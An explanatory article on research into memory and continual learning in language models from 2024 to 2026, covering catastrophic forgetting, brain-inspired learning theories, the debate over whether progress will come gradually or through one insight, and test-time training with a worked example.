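# Research on memory and continual learning in language models, 2024 to 2026, and whether it shows a missing ingredient arriving in steps

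## What language models can and cannot learn after release

Continual learning is a system's ability to acquire knowledge or skills while people are using it, and to keep them without losing older abilities. Humans and other animals learn continually throughout their lives. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. A company trains a model, freezes it and releases it, and conversations with users do not change it. Since 2024 researchers have published many partial remedies, but they disagree about whether these are steps towards a solution or whether a decisive idea is still missing.

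### Weights, gradient steps and the context window

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The calculation contains billions of numbers called weights, which start out random and which training adjusts. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes what a model knows at a given moment as a snapshot of its weights.

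Training works by small corrections. The training program runs a passage through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved, and shifts every weight slightly the opposite way:

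$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the shift. Each shift is called a gradient step. Pretraining applies an enormous number of these steps on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on narrower material, such as good answers to questions or tasks with a checkable result, and turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

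Distillation adjusts the weights of a "student" model until its probabilities match those of a "teacher" model, rather than training it to predict a piece of text. Theteacher and student can be the same model in two states. For example, a developer can record what a model predicts with a document in its context, then train the model to make the same predictions without the document. This moves information from the document into the weights, which is why distillation comes up so often in research on continual learning.

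A language model's context window holds the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's messages, its own replies and any attached files. The model can learn a task or a fact from this text without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020.

### A correction that does not last

Suppose a user is drafting grant applications for a museum with a chatbot, and the drafts keep giving the founding year as 1961. The user replies that the museum opened in 1916, and the drafts have the right year for the rest of the session because the correction is in the context window. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the correction and $y$ the answer, the model with weights $\theta$ now draws its answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. When the user makes the same request in a new session the next morning, the model draws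 from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The user's corrections and praise don't change $\theta$, and $c$ is no longer in the context, so the model is as likely to answer 1961 as it was before the correction.

A user can easily correct a wrong date again in a new session, but subtler things a model has learned are harder to restore. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model passage by passage. The first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but after Patel told it so and rewrote them, it began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, the model lost that grasp of Patel's taste, and no short sentence would have restored it.

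In October 2026, Google Research's post *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static, with no knowledge of anything after a fixed date. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) starts from the same limitation but reports an exception. An open model with 27 billion weights, given access to those weights and to its own graded answers, diagnosed a failure and edited the weights behind it without gradient steps. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose by 6.6 points. In one family of models, the smaller ones either made no edit or damaged themselves. The result concerns a deliberate repair, so it does not show whether a model could keep doing this through months of ordinary use.

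Freezing a model's weights also has advantages. If every user's feedback changed them, malicious users could train a public model to be abusive. A government institute that tests a model for dangerous capabilities also wants the released model to be the one it tested. Because deployed models do not learn from their users, such a test stays valid until the developer's next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

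### Catastrophic forgetting

A model could be updated overnight with a few gradient steps on the correction, but those steps can damage what it has already learned. McCloskey and Cohen named this problem "catastrophic interference" in 1989. They trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and the same sums reversed) until it answered all of them, and then trained it on the "twos". After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones.

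Language models can also lose old knowledge when they are trained on new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89%.

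Two features of the procedure cause this. A network does not keep each fact in its own place; the same weights serve many facts. And the loss on the new data contains nothing about the old data, so a gradient step moves the shared weights wherever the new examples require. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, make the first point exact in a stripped-down model. Each fact $i$ has a key, which stands for its subject:

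$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how similar the keys are. A gradient step on a new fact $b$ changes the network's internal state for an old fact $a$ in proportion to the overlap $k_b^\top k_a$. When the vectors have many dimensions, the $e_i$ are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the overlap is close to $\alpha$ for any pair of facts. Training on one new person therefore also changes the internal states for stored facts about everybody else, and these changes add up if the errors on the new facts all point the same way.

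Fine-tuning can make a network temporarily lose access to facts it still stores. Palit and colleagues pretrained a network on invented biographies in two sets, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those in B. Recall of A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, then partly recovered, although the fine-tuning data contained no facts from A. Only later did it decline slowly. Early fine-tuning had shifted all the internal states together towards the answers common in the new data, which made the facts in A harder to recall but left them intact. When the new people's answers resembled both sets, recall of both declined slowly, without the early collapse and recovery. A low score straight after fine-tuning may therefore mean either lost access or real erasure, and a single measurement is not enough to distinguish them. The slow decline is real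 in either case. This evidence covers the recall of facts, not skills.

Neural network researchers call the general trade-off between learning and retention the stability–plasticity dilemma. Freezing a network preserves what it knows but prevents it from learning, while training it freely on new material makes it forget. The most dependable compromise is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones so that the loss covers both. Lin and colleagues' objection applies here, because the more a model has learned, the more it must rehearse. Other methods slow changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or set aside separate weights for new ones. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes replay as "remarkably hard to beat" and nearly indispensable in the harder test settings.

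### The hippocampus and the cortex

People learn a new word in minutes without forgetting the words they already know. This is hard to explain if the brain works anything like these networks, because a network trained to recognise spoken words and then taught one new word by itself would overwrite existing words that depend on the same connections. According to *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words*, some human word learning is too quick to rely on such a network alone.

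The best-known answer is the theory of complementary learning systems, which divides learning between two parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores each new experience in its own set of neurons, so that memories barely overlap. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* describes how the hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex a little at a time, for instance during sleep, so that the cortex can learn from them. Because the replayed memories are mixed with others, the cortex never has to learn from one kind of example alone, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did when it was trained only on twos.

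Much of the engineering borrows from this two-part theory, including replay, paired fast and slow memories, and scheduled "sleep". But the theory oversimplifies the biology. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review findings that people also pick up regularities across experiences within minutes, and that the hippocampus takes part in this. They propose that the hippocampus has its own fast pathway, which keeps experiences separate, and a slower one, which represents them in overlapping ways. An AI method's resemblance to the two-part theory is not evidence that the method works.

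### What counts as continual learning

Under this definition, a system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment (while people are using it), which is close to a yes-or-no question. Its effectiveness is a matter of degree and depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful new knowledge and abilities from the updates, and how well it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before. A chatbot that starts afresh each morning lacks persistence because it reverts to an earlier state. Forgetting, by contrast, happens when new training overwrites part of an earlier state, as when a model's coding ability declines after training on legal documents.

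Three things often pass for continual learning.

A longer context window lets in-context learning go on for longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could already take in about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. But when the session ends, the window empties, and the model goes back to giving 1961 as the year the museum opened. A session that ran for months without a reset would be harder to distinguish from lasting learning, since lessons need only last as long as they are useful. Even then, everything learned would have to fit within the window's limit.

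Many chatbots save facts about a user in a database and put them back into the context window later. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. In the notation above, the notes supply $c$ again in a later session, while $\theta$ stays the same. The model and its notes together have changed, so they pass the yes-or-no test and have learned something. They do worse on the graded qualities, because a note contains only what was put into words and the system has to find it again at the right moment. Keeping a note is a different process from acquiring a skill, but experiments are needed to determine the extent to which better notes could make up for frozen weights.

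Periodic retraining by the developer does change the weights, and it can be cheaper than starting over. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a recipe, tested on models of up to 10 billion weights, that trains an existing model on new data and a small share of the old, and matches full retraining on both. But the learning happens between releases, in the developer's data centre and on data the developer chose. The paper calls this "release cadence, not continual learning". The distinction is less clear when updates are frequent. The coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to the legal and policy publication Lawfare, which nonetheless found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

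### Learning that makes later learning easier

A model that could take in new facts every day and forget nothing would still fall short of a good apprentice, who finds the hundredth job easier because of the first ninety-nine. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen distinguishes avoiding interference, which this model achieves, from cumulative learning, which the apprentice achieves, and argues that the field spent too long on avoiding interference.

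One argument that interference has become less severe is that developers train language models in stages on very different material, from web text to dialogues to problems with rewards, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Experiments also show that larger networks forget less than small ones, and that pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the 89% drop that Lin and colleagues measured, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may even forget more. Differences in training data probably explain part of the conflict. Developers use large, varied collections in each stage and can blend in older material, whereas Lin and colleagues fed a fairly small model one narrow fact at a time. Their test is harsher, but also much closer to learning from a single user's correction.

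Earlier training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. For a network that must keep learning, this is as bad as forgetting. Common training techniques reduce the problem.

In cumulative learning, learning one thing helps with others instead of harming them. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster (forward transfer) and may come to understand the old ones better because of it (backward transfer). Lampinen thinks current language models are weakest here. They do not learn an entirely new domain as efficiently or reliably as one would expect given the huge number of tasks they have trained on. They often learn a new task well inside the context window, but there is no general method for retaining what they learned beyond it. Cumulative learning is a higher standard than most tests of forgetting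 apply, because a method can score perfectly on retention without producing any transfer.

### A widely named gap

Many researchers and commentators say that general AI needs continual learning and that today's models lack it. They most often cite a June 2025 text by Patel on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview series. Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and argues that human workers are useful less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never held the instrument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast some months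 later. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does, and expected broken early versions of this ability to appear well before then.

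## The argument from a steady run of papers

Patel expects broken early versions of continual learning to come well before good ones, and so takes a side in an older dispute. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements across a whole industry, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected it to advance through a few powerful insights that could put one project far ahead. Anyone who reads the recent papers on memory and learning as steps towards a solution is applying Hanson's view to one ability.

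### Granular and one-insight progress

Progress towards a capability is granular when it comes through many partial improvements, none of which supplies most of the gain. It is one-insight progress, also called lumpy progress, when the capability stays largely absent until a single idea supplies most of it. Let $C_0$ be the level of the ability at the start, $C_n$ the level people want, and $C_i$ the level after the $i$-th improvement. The share of the gain that improvement $i$ supplies is

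$$s_i = \frac{C_i - C_{i-1}}{C_n - C_0}$$

In one-insight progress, one idea's share $s_i$ is above one half, and the levels before it stay close to $C_0$. In granular progress, the number of ideas $n$ is large and every $s_i$ is below one half. Continual learning could fit neither description, for example if two ideas supply 45% each.

The formula can mislead when improvements depend on one another. The first atomic bomb required many separate advances, none of which produced an explosion by itself. When the last one was in place, the yield went from zero to around 20 kilotons. The formula attributes the whole gain to that last advance, though it may have mattered no more than the others. A sudden gain is therefore weak evidence that a single idea caused it.

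Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on what is measured. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady improvement at each step then looks like a jump in usefulness. In June 2025 Patel expected labs to release continual learning in stages, but the economic value of models to still rise abruptly once it worked. The definitions here apply to the ability to learn and retain, not to revenue.

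### Warning time and the first lab's lead

How continual learning arrives matters for takeoff, the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. If it arrives in small steps, people will use weak versions first and find out what goes wrong when a model changes from week to week. The institutes that test models will also have time to replace tests that assume frozen weights. If it arrives through one insight, the last system before the insight will look much like its predecessors, and people may get little warning.

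Whether progress comes in small steps or one large one also affects how far ahead the first lab gets. Rivals can copy a small improvement before it has earned its inventor much. An idea that supplies most of the ability is worth more, and continual learning might make the advantage grow by itself. Copies of one model could work in thousands of firms and pool what they learned, which would improve the model, attract more customers and bring in more experience. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case, in which an AI with a new architecture searches for further insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results, and so keeps extending its lead.

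However, a single insight doesn't necessarily give anyone a lasting lead. An idea that fits on a page is easy to leak, and if it also takes few resources to use, many groups can adopt it. How long the lead lasts depends on secrecy and on how much the first lab can do before the others catch up.

### Four premises

The argument from the papers has four premises:

1. Continual learning is what today's language models lack and general AI needs.
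2. The papers make progress on that ability and not on something else.
3. Their gains add up.
4. The record would look different if one insight were still needed.

If all four hold, the missing ingredient is arriving in steps. If only the first fails, continual learning may still be arriving in steps, but it is not the missing ingredient.

The first premise could mean that continual learning is the only thing missing or, more weakly, that it is one gap among several. Patel does not hold the stronger view. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) predicts that by 2030 the labs will have made significant progress on continual learning, but models will still not have automated all knowledge work because further gaps will have come to light. He had already seen models acquire general understanding, reasoning and the ability to learn from a few examples, each of which had once looked sufficient.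 In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, suggests that people may generalise better than models because they learn continuously from feedback, have better representations of images and other non-text input, or use mechanisms nobody yet understands.

Lampinen goes further and doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that models have begun to produce new insights even though they learn new fields less efficiently than people do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Transformer contrasts with Patel and Sutskever, instead disputes how hard the problem is. None of these objections refutes the weak reading of the premise, but few people defend the strong reading, even among those who regard continual learning as a major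 bottleneck.

An example of the ability helps in assessing the second premise. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that a lab could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. An employee learns such things from a colleague's remarks and from practice. A paper's method might make it easier to train a model on macrophages, or let a model read a longer laboratory manual, without improving a model's ability to learn as the employee does.

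Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how an AI might work like the brain, raised this objection when a commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network turns a document directly into a small addition to a model's weights. Byrnes liked the idea but did not count it as "real" continual learning, which Byrnes takes to mean building new concepts on top of other new concepts, as a student of linear algebra must. By the definition used here, a system that stores a document in its weights and keeps it for later sessions has acquired some knowledge, but that result alone gives no evidence about whether the system can meet Byrnes's more demanding standard.

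Gains from different methods don't always add up. Two methods may fix the same fault, so a model with both does little better than a model with either. A method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Researchers can also overestimate how much a list of known improvements explains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations in small experiments and could account for less than 10× of an estimated 22,000× gain in training efficiency.

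Continual learning poses an extra difficulty because gains have to accumulate within one system over time as well as across papers. Byrnes expects that a model that thinks about its experience and trains on its written conclusions will sometimes train on mistakes, and that it will then reason confidently from them and get worse over many rounds. Fresh evidence from experiments, or from people who check the conclusions, might prevent this. Even if a method works for one update, researchers therefore still have to show that it works over a hundred.

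The fourth premise connects the record to the conclusion. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the ability is arriving granularly, $I$ the hypothesis that one insight is still missing, and $R$ the record of papers. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(I \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid I)}$$

The papers favour $G$ only to the extent that they would have been less likely under $I$. As an invented example, suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks such a record is 90% likely under $G$ and 60% likely under $I$. They should move to odds of 3 to 2 in favour of $G$, or a probability of 60%. The actual likelihood under $I$ is probably not very low, because continual learning is a prominent problem in a well-funded field, and researchers can publish partial remedies whether or not these lead anywhere. The number of papers is therefore poor evidence. Their findings,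 and whether later papers built on earlier ones, could be much better evidence.

### The case that it will come by degrees

Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning. OpenAI thought GPT-3's in-context learning remarkable enough to mention in the paper's title, but GPT-3 did not fully solve the problem. Models have since become much better at understanding what is in the context window, the windows have grown, and both can still improve. Patel expects labs to release something they call continual learning, which will partly deserve the name, and then to need perhaps another five to ten years to reach the human level. The comparison also gives some support to the view that progress comes in large steps, since GPT-3 was itself a conspicuous jump.

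Patel also gives reasons to expect that the first lab will not dominate the market. In Patel's view, a lab is more likely to make some initial progress and release the feature, which would let rivals work out how it was built, than to produce a complete solution suddenly. Patel agrees that a sudden, complete solution would be "game set match", a phrase borrowed from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Labs have claimed self-reinforcing advantages before, from chat users and from synthetic data, but competition has still grown fiercer. Patel is not sure why, but suggests poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering.

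The copy of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* on the writer Gwern's website includes a further reason, diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of a model working as consultants each learn a great deal, the next thousand learn less, and the millionth may see nothing the others missed. Patel suspects that the total learned will follow a power law in the number of copies. If what a lab learns from $N$ copies grows as $N^a$, and $a$ is, for illustration, 0.3, then a lab with ten times as many copies as its rival learns only twice as much. The argument depends on the value of $a$, which nobody has measured. If $a$ were close to 1, the larger lab would keep nearly all of its advantage.

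Hanson argues more generally from research on innovation, which finds that most of innovation's value comes from many small advances. He also argues that "intelligence" covers so many mental tasks that one architectural idea is unlikely to improve them all at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress, as measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all earlier Go programs without studying human games, Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would change it more.

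This supports a prior expectation that any field will progress in small steps, without relying on any papers about memory. It is not very specific, though. Hanson grants that large jumps occur, such as nuclear weapons, and citations measure how much attention a paper received, which can differ from how much ability it added. Ng makes a similar forecast based on current practice. Labs improve models piecemeal, by preparing data for one field or building simulated environments for one kind of task, and Ng expects this to keep producing rapid progress whether or not a breakthrough makes the work less laborious.

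### The case for a different algorithm

Byrnes thinks that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a much better one, fairly simple at its core, has yet to be found. The main evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with similar layers, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The genome that specifies it is small, and evolution had little time to change it between the apes and us. Yet humans with brains of this same design later invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex does this, but no simulation based on them has any practical use today.

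On this view, continual learning is part of what the better algorithm does, and engineers cannot simply add it to a language model. People can work out an unfamiliar subject, such as cryptocurrency, when they need to. Language models lack this ability, and engineers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and task-by-task engineering. Byrnes does not deny that these workarounds improve. In early 2026 Byrnes stopped using the word "plateau" to describe the future of language models and compared them with chess engines, which keep getting better at chess. Byrnes would therefore also expect many papers reporting better memory modules and more efficient fine-tuning, which is the most serious problem for the fourth premise.

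Byrnes's forecast is extreme. Training the new kind of AI would take about a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022, and perhaps only a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything clearly relevant to general AI, it would need zero to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. It would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most. The discovery would probably come from researchers who work on toy models and publish openly, and once it was known, tens of thousands of groups could use it.

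Byrnes concedes to Hanson that technologies with great potential for profit seldom leap ahead because of an idea that someone could have had years earlier. But he points out that it has happened, with wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, and that a simple idea can be hard to find. For example, researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed an elegant framework for it.

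The brain proves that a better learning algorithm than today's is possible. The claims that this algorithm is based on one idea, and that the remaining progress would follow within two years of the first impressive result, depend instead on Byrnes's own judgement of what the brain computes, which other specialists dispute.

### Whether weak versions come first

In reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that someone will have a weaker version of a better paradigm before anyone has the complete one, and that people will combine it with language models wherever that helps. Progress may then follow the existing trend or speed up without a sudden jump. Greenblatt also argues that the weaker version will use computing power inefficiently, so more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody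 with a large data centre should be able to train a system that automates much of AI research.

Greenblatt thinks an algorithm with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to get from that core to current systems. For an algorithm like the brain's, the slow part might be making it efficient. A first version could need a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take a while.

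Another commenter added an argument from evolution. Natural selection proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of parts that help individually. There might be 20 of them, and an AI with only some might be very expensive to run or about as capable as an unskilled worker. The commenter also noted that one of the 20 could still supply most of the value. Engineers also don't have to discover the parts in evolution's order, and in a different order the parts may not help individually, just as a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in.

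Byrnes accepts that weak versions will exist but denies that they will give much warning. Byrnes thinks that language models already do so much that a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it does something they cannot, and that by then it will be nearly finished. Byrnes also does not expect anyone to gain much by adding parts of the brain's design to language models, because researchers already know the parts that would transfer. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs came fairly close to good human players, and that their successors used a great deal of computing to pass the best. If AI follows that pattern, language models will do a large part of human work before the new paradigm arrives, and a small group with little computing power will not be the one to build it.

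Greenblatt's argument about learning during use is stronger than Byrnes's. A model that learned from its users only clumsily would still be worth having, and a lab could add the clumsy method to a model that already knows a great deal. Byrnes's position is harder to answer if the missing ability is inventing whole systems of new concepts, because a weak version of that may be useless to customers. Even then, the warning signs would appear in obscure work on toy models rather than in papers on memory in language models.

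### Mixed and open positions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a mixture of the two patterns in a comment on Patel's essay. In the scenario, labs first learn to update their models every month or week instead of every several months. Then, partway through 2027, AI systems that automate much of the research find a more principled method, closer to human learning. When he commented, Kokotajlo still expected this order of events, but later.

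Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Kokotajlo answers that they only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and within a few years models can write all the code and help analyse the experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to one to three. The new insights that Lampinen credits to models without continual learning somewhat support Kokotajlo. They show that a system can contribute to research without learning as people do, but not that it can find the idea needed for continual learning.

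Kokotajlo also suggests that a principled solution may be unnecessary. Practice in enough varied environments might teach a model to adapt to any new job within its context window, using notes it saves to files. Or a large group of agents could learn together by identifying skills that customers want, building training environments for them and updating the shared model. Such a group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn a job sooner. This approach would fail for skills that can't be practised in parallel, such as winning a war, which is Kokotajlo's example.

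If the mixture is right, the papers so far would look the same as they would under purely granular progress, and anyone who extended the trend would misjudge the pace of the second phase. Rivals would also have much less time to copy the leader than Patel assumes.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) separates two things that the debate tends to join, the need for a new idea and a jump in ability. Alexander expects that if language models stop improving with scale, the labs will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have lying around, and that progress will then resume from where it stopped, at about the same rate. For the waiting time Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for $a$ years will probably last about as long again. One form of it gives the probability that the wait exceeds $t$ years as

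$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a + t}$$

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. For that age, the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. These are rough starting figures because the formula doesn't account for how hard the problem is. Byrnes would reject the other half of the argument, because in Byrnes's view a new paradigm would surpass language models very soon after matching them.

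Lampinen leaves both possibilities open and ties each to something researchers can build. The first is that existing methods are enough. A system would write notes and inferences, retrieve them when needed, and later distil them into its weights. The obstacles may be mostly practical, since updating a model often, or differently for each user, is expensive. That cost should fall, because developers can reach a given level of performance with ever smaller models. Lampinen still sees a limit to this approach, because no context window can hold arbitrarily many notes and no developer can distil every conversation.

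The second path requires a more fundamental change. Language models have a hard boundary between what they pick up in the context window and what training puts into their weights, and Lampinen regards this boundary as artificial. Brains also have several learning systems, but their timescales overlap. Connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for events covers spans from less than a minute to far longer. Cumulative learning may depend on systems that work together across all these timescales. If so, better notes and more frequent fine-tuning would not be enough, and the most important papers would be those on methods that change a model's weights as it processes text.

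## Test-time training: weights that change while the model reads

Lampinen's second path requires models without a hard boundary between the context window and the weights. Test-time training weakens that boundary because the model updates some of its weights by gradient steps while it processes an input. Researchers call the weights that change during use fast weights, and the ones that stay fixed after ordinary training slow weights. The idea of fast weights dates from the 1980s. Much of the work since 2024 has aimed to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, a more practical goal than continual learning.

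Most of today's language models process text with a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. Keys and queries are used for matching, and the value holds the content to pass on. The layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, compares each new query with every stored key, and returns a blend of the values whose keys match best. This loses almost no information, but the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size. This keeps the computation per token constant, but some information is lost.

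Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed making that state a small model with its own weights and training it on the text as it comes in. They reasoned that pretraining compresses a vast body of text into a network's weights, so the same procedure might compress one long document.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Each of Sun and colleagues' layers contains a small model $f$ with fast weights $W$. When a token $x_t$ arrives, the slow weights $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ turn it into a key and a value. The small model should return the value when it receives the key, and the inner loss is the squared error between the two:

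$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

One gradient step changes the fast weights, and the updated model then answers the token's query:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad z_t = f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$$

The layer passes $z_t$ on to the rest of the network. This cycle, called the inner loop, runs whenever the model reads, both in training and after release. It needs no outside feedback because the text supplies both the key and the value.

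Lowering the inner loss is useful only if it improves next-token predictions, so the outer loop trains the network to make it do that. During ordinary training, the developer runs the inner loop over a text, measures how well the whole network predicted each next token, and adjusts the slow weights to improve those predictions. The slow weights include $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, so the outer loop determines which aspects of a token the memory stores and how the network looks them up. It can also set the starting fast weights $W_0$ and the size of each inner step. Because the predictions depend on the inner gradient steps, the outer gradient has to pass through them, which requires gradients of gradients. After release, the slow weights stay frozen and only the inner loop continues.

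Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) show how much the outer loop matters with a small experiment in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, using sequences of 128 tokens. They removed attention from a small network, leaving only the latest token as input, and updated its weights with gradient steps on the text it was reading. The steps barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the outer loop had instead optimized the starting weights for performance after the steps, the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

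### A memory with two weights

The smallest useful example has a memory with two fast weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, which returns $w \cdot k$ for a key $k$. Let the learning rate be 1, and put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so that the gradient is simply the error times the key. (Without the ½, a learning rate of ½ gives the same steps.) The update is then

$$w \leftarrow w - (w \cdot k - v)\,k$$

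The memory starts at $w = (0, 0)$. The first token has the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 2. The memory returns 0, so the error is −2, and the step gives $w = (2, 0)$. The key $(1, 0)$ now returns 2, so one step has stored the pair.

The second token has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value −1. The memory returns $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is too high by 2.2, and the step gives

$$w = (2, 0) - 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, -1.76)$$

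Storing the second pair makes the second key return −1, as it should, but it also makes the first key return 0.68 instead of 2.

The damage depends on the overlap between the keys, which is $(1, 0) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6$. The second step changed the first answer by $-2.2 \times 0.6 = -1.32$. If the second key had been $(0, 1)$, the overlap would have been zero and the memory would have kept both pairs. Palit and colleagues found the same kind of overlap behind forgetting in fine-tuned networks, while here it causes forgetting within a single text.

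The memory could have stored both pairs, since $w = (2, -2.75)$ returns 2 for the first key and −1 for the second. Training on the two pairs repeatedly would reach these weights, which is why replay works, but the inner loop normally sees each token once. Two weights usually can't store a third pair as well. Practical memories have millions of weights, but they have to handle texts of 100,000 tokens or more. The outer loop can limit the interference by learning keys that overlap less and by taking smaller steps on unimportant tokens.

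### Larger steps and larger memories

Sun and colleagues built two versions of their language model, at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The memory was a single matrix in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP. On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear predicted about as well as Mamba, a modern recurrent network. On texts of 8,000 tokens, both versions did better than Mamba. On texts of 32,000 tokens, Mamba stopped benefiting from further context after about 16,000 tokens, while both versions continued to improve.

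Speed was the main obstacle, because each gradient step starts from the result of the previous one, so a computer can't calculate them all at once. Sun and colleagues compromised by computing the gradients for 16 tokens at a time. Compared with computing all 2,048 from the same starting weights, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change in their tests. But TTT-MLP still spent much of its time moving weights in and out of the chip's memory.

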